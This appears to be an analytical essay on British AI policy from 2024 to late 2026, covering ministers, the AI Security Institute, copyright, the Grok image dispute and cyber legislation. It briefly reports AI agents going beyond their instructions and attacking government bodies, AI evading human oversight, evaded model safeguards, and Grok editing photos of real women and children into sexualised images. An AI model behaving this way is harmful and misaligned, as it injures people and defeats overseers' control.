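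Clifford also proposed AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get easier planning approval and better access to electricity. In his statement to the Commons, Kyle named Culham in Oxfordshire, the home of Britain's fusion research, as the first pilot. Among the recommendations on skills, BCS highlighted the need to train tens of thousands more AI professionals and to attract a larger share of the world's top 1,000 researchers.

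The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan One Year On*, published after Kyle had left, reports that by January 2026 the government had named five growth zones, opened Isambard-AI, committed £2 billion to computing power and set up funding of up to £500 million for British AI companies through a Sovereign AI Unit. These are mostly commitments and openings, which give little evidence of whether the economy grew faster.

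The same caution applies to private investment. Kyle often cited the £24.3 billion of AI-related commitments made at an investment summit in October 2024. Kit Malthouse, a Conservative MP and former minister on the Commons committee, asked him for a list of the projects so that MPs could track them, because in his experience such announcements often "never quite transpire".

Kyle also wanted the government to use AI itself. In November 2024 DSIT opened a trial of a GOV.UK chatbot to 15,000 businesses, and it was testing Microsoft's Copilot assistant with up to 20,000 civil servants. Officials had at first advised Kyle not to associate himself closely with the chatbot in case it embarrassed him, but he launched it personally. He admitted to MPs that it had answered in French at one point. Kyle was less keen on a watchdog for the government's own AI, an idea raised by the government's chief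 scientific adviser. He told peers that such a body would struggle to cover so many uses.

### The copyright consultation and Baroness Kidron

Clifford recommended making Britain's rules on text and data mining at least as competitive as the European Union's. Ministers had already opened a consultation on these rules on 17 December 2024, with four options: leave copyright law unchanged, require a licence in every case, allow mining with few restrictions, or allow it unless the owner opted out. They preferred the opt-out, combined with rules making developers more open about what they trained on.

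Under that option, a developer could copy any work it had lawful access to, including for commercial training, unless the owner had reserved the rights in a machine-readable form. The government hoped this would give developers legal certainty and owners a way to refuse or negotiate payment. Musicians, writers and publishers objected that the burden would fall on them. An owner can put a notice on their own website but has little control over copies elsewhere, and an opt-out does not affect models that developers have already trained.

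Vallance had called in 2023 for a broad freedom to mine text and data. As a minister he was more careful. Before the consultation, he told peers that many creative people used AI themselves and that finding an approach to suit both sides was "not straightforward".

The opposition acted through the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which mainly covered other subjects, such as digital identity, NHS records and a map of underground pipes and cables. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, proposed amendments to make AI companies follow British copyright law and reveal which works they had used. The Lords passed them in January 2025, against the government's wishes, and the Commons removed them.

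Kidron then concentrated on transparency, arguing that owners could not enforce their rights without knowing who had copied their work. On 12 May peers backed her by 272 votes to 125, and they defeated the government several more times before giving way in June. Ministers replied that it was wrong to legislate on one part of the problem before they had studied the consultation responses. This was a fair procedural point, but creators had already waited through failed talks on a code under the Conservatives.

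The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025 with neither an opt-out exception nor a duty on AI companies to disclose their training data. It required the government to publish an economic assessment of the consultation's options and a report on the use of copyrighted works in AI development, both within nine months, and to update Parliament after six. Kidron had won these deadlines but no new rights for copyright owners. In 2026 the government's progress dashboard showed that work on Clifford's reform had yet to begin, according to CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan 2026 progress report*.

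### Paris and the AI Security Institute

In February 2025 France hosted the third AI summit, after Bletchley and Seoul. About 60 countries signed its declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, including China and India, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" and did not deal properly with national security, according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*.

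Kyle changed "Safety" in AISI's name to "Security" a few days later, on 14 February, at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, whose remit would include AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. AISI would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre.

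The government said AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that it never had, and that other parts of DSIT dealt with discrimination. Fortune (2025) reported that Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, also insisted it had worked on security from the start. This was mostly true of its testing of frontier models. But in November 2024, three months before the change, a Lords committee had asked Kyle about biased algorithms, and he had named AISI among the resources that could help. The change therefore ruled out some work that he had associated with AISI.

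In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said AISI's scientists were still studying how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic". This was a wider focus than *Computing* had expected, which was mainly cybersecurity and crime. Kyle also told AISI to test models from any country, whether or not their developers released them openly. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just surprised the industry with a powerful open model. Kyle said the results of this work would go to allies but not to the public.

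He also promised that testing was "not a barrier to market access". AISI could tell a developer about a dangerous weakness it found, but could not stop the model's release. Kyle reported that the safeguards on every model AISI had tested could be evaded.

In December Kyle had told MPs that AISI needed independence in law because he did not want "games played with it by any Minister of the day, including me". Ten weeks later he changed its name and announced new priorities in a speech. The changes may well have been sensible, but the bill was meant to stop AISI's direction from depending on one minister's judgment.

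### Was Kyle too close to the technology companies?

The Munich announcement included an agreement with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to explore how AI could improve public services and speed up research. The government hoped to sign similar agreements with other companies. In July 2025 it announced one with Google Cloud, which included training for civil servants, and another with OpenAI on public services, infrastructure and security research.

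Holmes said the government "seems to have changed tack, siding instead with the US and Big Tech", according to Lewis Silkin. Critics could cite some of Kyle's own evidence. He told peers that DSIT had been through a "culture change" and was talking to every company that wanted to build data centres or supply government with data services. When he promised MPs that the AI bill would not disrupt existing arrangements, he added that this was important "to the sector, which might be listening".

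Kyle's most criticised remark was that governments should show "statecraft" towards large technology companies, which sounded as if he meant to treat them as foreign powers. He used the word before the Commons committee in December 2024 when answering a question about social media algorithms and that summer's riots. He said Britain could not make the internet safe by legislating alone, and would have to deal with companies in a way ministers had previously reserved for their counterparts abroad. He also said access to British society should be "a privilege and not a right", and pointed to a power he had just used to make platforms tackle intimate image abuse.

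In context, Kyle was describing how to put pressure on companies. His approach also reflects Britain's limited leverage. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, notes that the country lacks both America's direct influence over the industry and the European Union's power to shape markets. British ministers therefore have to do a lot by negotiation.

The agreements are a more serious problem than the vocabulary. In the Munich press release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could help government agencies and promised to keep working with AISI on testing. DSIT was therefore looking for commercial opportunities with a company whose models its own institute evaluated. Kyle's blunt report on evaded safeguards is some evidence that AISI was not lenient with its partners. Still, making AISI an arm's-length body would have partly separated the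 testing from the commercial work.

### Why the AI bill stalled

Many observers blamed Donald Trump for the delay. Anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers were holding the bill back until at least the summer of 2025 to please his administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump*. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee, was among those worried. The timing of events in February fits that explanation. JD Vance, the American vice-president, attacked "excessive regulation" in Paris, and within days Britain had refused to sign the declaration and dropped "safety" from AISI's name.

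American pressure is a plausible reason for the AI bill's delay in early 2025, though the direct evidence comes from anonymous sources. It cannot explain why the bill was late to begin with, because ministers had already left it out of the King's Speech in July 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Kyle also promised legislation at the Financial Times conference the day after Trump's election.

Growth policy is a weaker explanation if ministers described the bill accurately. They said it would cover only a handful of companies and add nothing to what those companies had already agreed. Vallance told peers that industry leaders at the October investment summit had wanted some guidelines because companies did not have enough certainty. On that view, the bill would have helped investment.

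Growth probably affected how hard Kyle pushed for the AI bill. Within days of taking office, after a classified briefing on cyber-security, he asked the Leader of the House of Commons for an extra bill on the subject, and the government agreed to introduce one. He commissioned Clifford's plan in the same week. He never pursued the AI bill with the same urgency, although he told peers he was "swiftly" putting AISI on a statutory footing.

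The copyright dispute best explains the last delay under Kyle. Clark had linked AI legislation to copyright as early as September 2024, and after months of defeats in the Lords, ministers had good reason to expect peers to attach copyright amendments to any AI bill. Putting both subjects in one larger bill might have avoided a second fight. But a short safety measure, which Kyle had described in December as settled, then had to wait for the resolution of a dispute that successive governments had failed to resolve.

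### What Clark and Vallance did

Clark's brief covered AI law, testing, growth and copyright, but other ministers did much of the public work. Kyle announced the main decisions on the AI bill and AISI. Baroness Jones, another DSIT minister, took the data bill through the Lords, and Chris Bryant, who worked in both DSIT and the culture department, handled much of the copyright argument in the Commons. Clark's clearest public intervention on AI law was her conference remark about copyright, which was also a better guide to the AI bill's future than Kyle's narrower account.

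Vallance had no AI job title, but he was often the minister who explained AI policy to the Lords. In the November 2024 debate he said the government would keep relying on existing regulators, as the Conservatives had, with new rules only for the most advanced models. He called this closer to the American approach than the European one. He also promoted the new Regulatory Innovation Office, meant to help regulators approve new technologies faster, and said his 2023 theme of "pro-innovation" regulation would continue under Labour.

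His other AI work was mainly about research. He and Kyle supported a £25 million fund to apply science to problems that individual departments had failed to solve. In November 2025, under Kendall, DSIT published a strategy for AI in science, backed by up to £137 million. Its aims were to give researchers better data and computing power and speed up work such as drug discovery. Vallance stayed at DSIT after both Kyle and Clark had left, and later became chair of the AI Taskforce.

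## Liz Kendall and Kanishka Narayan, September 2025 to December 2026

Kendall moved to DSIT from the Department for Work and Pensions on 5 September 2025. Narayan, who had been an MP for fourteen months, became her AI minister two days later. They inherited an unpublished AI bill and a copyright consultation to which ministers had not yet responded.

Kendall's first proposal on regulation, in October 2025, was an AI Growth Lab, a group of sandboxes in which the government or a regulator would relax particular rules for a limited time. DSIT's call for evidence listed healthcare, professional services, transport and advanced manufacturing as likely places to start. It ruled out changes to consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. Vallance had called for an AI sandbox in March 2023, and it was still a proposal in October 2025.

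The Growth Lab was meant for companies that use AI in regulated sectors. Labour had promised in 2024 to put duties on frontier developers, but the Growth Lab would not have done so, and the King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill.

### Grok and the ban on nudification tools

Kendall's hardest dispute with a technology company was over sexualised images on X, Elon Musk's social network. Around the new year, users were asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women and children to make them appear undressed. X responded on 9 January 2026 by limiting image generation to paying subscribers, which Downing Street called insulting. Kendall said she would support Ofcom, the online safety regulator, if it decided to block X in Britain.

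Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The same day, Kendall told the Commons that she would bring into force an offence of creating intimate images of people without their consent. Parliament had passed the offence seven months earlier in the Data (Use and Access) Act. She also confirmed a plan from December to ban the supply of nudification tools, which are made to produce such images.

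X gave way within days and said it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia had already put pressure on X by blocking Grok, but Kendall could point to a regulator that could impose large fines and ask a court to block a service. No British regulator has comparable powers over a company that refuses to let AISI test a model.

Narayan later claimed much of the credit. In a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he said he was proud to be the minister who banned the use of AI to create such images, and to have stood up to "the richest man in the world" alongside his secretary of state. He also said he had announced a social media ban for under-16s. Online safety was in his brief, so he worked on all of this, but Kendall made the main announcements on Grok and held the legal powers.

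### Copyright: no preferred option

In the consultation that Kyle had opened in December 2024, only 3% of those who answered DSIT's online survey supported the government's proposal to let developers train on any work unless its owner opted out. Another 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case. People with a stake in the outcome chose to respond, so the figures do not measure public opinion, but ministers could see how little support they had among the people they hoped to reassure.

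On 18 March 2026, at the end of the nine months Parliament had allowed, the government published its report on copyright and AI and its economic assessment. The government no longer had a preferred option, which was a concession to musicians, writers and publishers who had feared that ministers would bring in the opt-out. But the government did not give them the disclosure rules that Baroness Kidron had fought for, and developers still faced the legal uncertainty they had complained about since 2023.

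### British chips and the cyber-security bill

Kendall also tried to make the government a customer of British AI companies. In November 2025 DSIT promised up to £100 million to buy AI chips from British firms once the chips met a set standard. The guaranteed first order is meant to help new chip companies raise money, which is often difficult until they have a buyer. James Wise, a venture capitalist, became chair of the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies. The sums were small compared with the £31 billion that American technology companies had pledged to Britain during President Trump's state visit that September.

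Narayan's clearest legislative work as a junior minister was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Kyle had requested in his first days in office. Narayan made the written statement on it in November 2025, according to Cyber Exchange's *What are the key areas of focus* (2025). The bill extends existing security rules for essential services to more companies and gives regulators stronger powers. By autumn 2026, the government was using it as an AI law, although it was not written as one.

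### Narayan's first months in cabinet

Burnham broke up DSIT in July 2026, abolishing Kendall's job and expanding Narayan's. Narayan soon had to answer much more alarming questions than Kendall had. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. There were also reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

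On 7 September Narayan told the Commons that frontier agents were increasingly able to act on their own. He then set out the government's approach to regulation in an article for the Times. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to him about that approach on 16 September. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had not sent cabinet colleagues a letter about AI regulation, and enclosed the article instead. He said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

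Ministers usually write to their colleagues when they want agreement on a new policy. The denial suggests that Narayan had not yet sought their agreement to an AI law, whatever he thought of the idea.

Narayan's public message that month was about defence. He called on countries to prepare for attacks (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*) and said that testing was not enough (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). This was a change of emphasis for a government whose main safety policy since 2023 had been testing. AISI can find that a model is good at hacking, but a hospital still needs secure computers to withstand an attack that uses it.

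A few days later Narayan complained that there was too much "doomerism" about AI in Westminster. He wanted the government to find a middle ground between that and "boomerism", or excessive enthusiasm (Politics Home, *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026). By 2 December he sounded more worried. Lynch (2026), in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*, reported that Narayan had suggested he was himself concerned about extinction. The two views are compatible, but it had become harder for him to dismiss the people calling for a law.

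### Has Britain already banned superintelligence?

At Labour's conference in late September, Narayan said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. His reasons, as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, were that Britain lacks the electricity and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model of the usual kind there. Narayan was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

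The copyright argument starts from the fact that Britain has no general copyright exception for commercial AI training. A developer who copies protected works there without permission therefore risks infringing copyright.

But John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer can lawfully train on its own material or on material it has licensed, though licensing a large enough collection would be difficult and expensive. Training on unlicensed works is also unlikely to be a crime. The owners would normally have to sue, and a developer with enough money might take that risk.

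The law also has little effect on training in other countries. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed Breese to the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain.

Narayan's description of Britain's infrastructure in 2026 was fair, but the government was trying to change that situation through Clifford's action plan. Until March, the government had also preferred to loosen the copyright rules that Narayan was now citing as a safeguard.

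He was probably right that nobody was about to build superintelligence in Britain, but that offers little protection if an American or Chinese company builds it. The agents in the September reports came from American labs. Narayan made a similar point two weeks later, when he said that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island". Copyright law is also no substitute for the bill Labour had promised, which was meant to make companies hand over models for testing, no matter where they had trained them.

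### The measures of 12 October 2026

Narayan announced his main programme on 12 October, in a speech at Imperial College London and a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Some of it was already under way. AISI, which by then had more than 100 technical specialists, was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan said the government had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the American government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. The word "retain" suggests ministers did not take this access for granted.

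The government had also finished two pilots in which its cyber-security staff used frontier AI to look for weaknesses in its software. They found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 code repositories (stores of a program's source code) in 18 departments. The written statement does not give their severity, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) calls them "potential" vulnerabilities. Still, this was the most concrete result in the package, and Narayan announced an urgent extension of the work.

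Narayan's other measures were at an earlier stage. Officials were drawing up plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm by going beyond their instructions, which could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. The plans would have to cover how to find out what went wrong, contain it and help the people affected. Narayan called these "the first steps", so Britain did not yet have a working response system.

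He was also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, such as a way to report near misses. The changes might also cover loss of control, when an AI system evades human oversight.

The government would also "explore" how British expertise in hardware could help with verification, which means giving outsiders a way to check a developer's claims about how it built or runs a system. For example, if countries agreed to limit the computing power used to train a model, they would need a way to confirm that each developer had kept to the limit. The Cabinet Office promised details of its support for this work in the coming months.

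Narayan told AI companies that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. He did not say what would happen if they did. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and described the factory inspectors of 1833, whom Parliament created because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison supports his case for expert institutions. But the 1833 inspectors could enter a mill and enforce the law there, whereas AISI relies on companies to give it access.

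### A new clause in the cyber bill

A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it understand how AI cyber-security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an Act, and a consultation with industry would follow.

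In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that the clause went much further. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, even if it was based abroad. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. Smith objected that ministers had added this at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament about one day to examine it.

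Both accounts can be right, because ministers often take wide powers for a narrow stated purpose. Much would depend on the secondary legislation. Even on Smith's reading, the clause would reach a developer through the essential services that depend on its models, a less direct route than the bill Kyle had described. The clause could still give Britain its first binding powers over some frontier developers, though the government had not presented the bill containing it as AI legislation.

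### Burnham takes the lead

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He called this a "dangerous tipping point" and asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on the risks. The previous weekend he had questioned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their own research.

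Burnham wants governments to agree on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public, in science and medicine for example, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

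Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham hopes to turn the guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" there. AISI was to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. The first three guardrails could become checkable rules, but the fourth is closer to a general aim. The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement because China and the United States are both members, though their membership also makes strict terms difficult to agree.

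Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. The Budget had provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The announcement gave a single total for all these purposes, so AISI's share is unclear.

A recent cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions made the domestic side more urgent. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, although the investigation was continuing. He ordered a review of every department's defences and promised another amendment to the cyber bill, but the amendment would only commit the government to reviewing whether the new rules should cover its own services.

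### Reynolds rejects an AI law

None of this committed the government to passing an AI law. It would seek international agreement before introducing dedicated legislation at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 6 December Reynolds, the business secretary, went further, telling the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026).

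Reynolds also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release, days after Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for such testing to become the norm. He worried mainly that companies might respond to a British law by withholding their newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). Officials feared that a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American systems. That access matters to British security because AISI had found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

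There is some evidence that companies hold products back. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Smith blamed regulation, but Britain had no AI law, and the EU's figure was only four percentage points higher despite its much stricter rules. An average across all releases may also be a poor guide to how a company would treat its most powerful model.

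Reynolds's argument is stronger for a country acting alone than for one acting with others, which is why the Manchester Compact matters so much to the government's position. Byrne said Britain did not have to wait and that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Companies would then have to meet British rules to sell to British customers, a condition Kyle had ruled out for AISI's tests in 2025. This would work only if companies valued those customers more than they disliked the rules.
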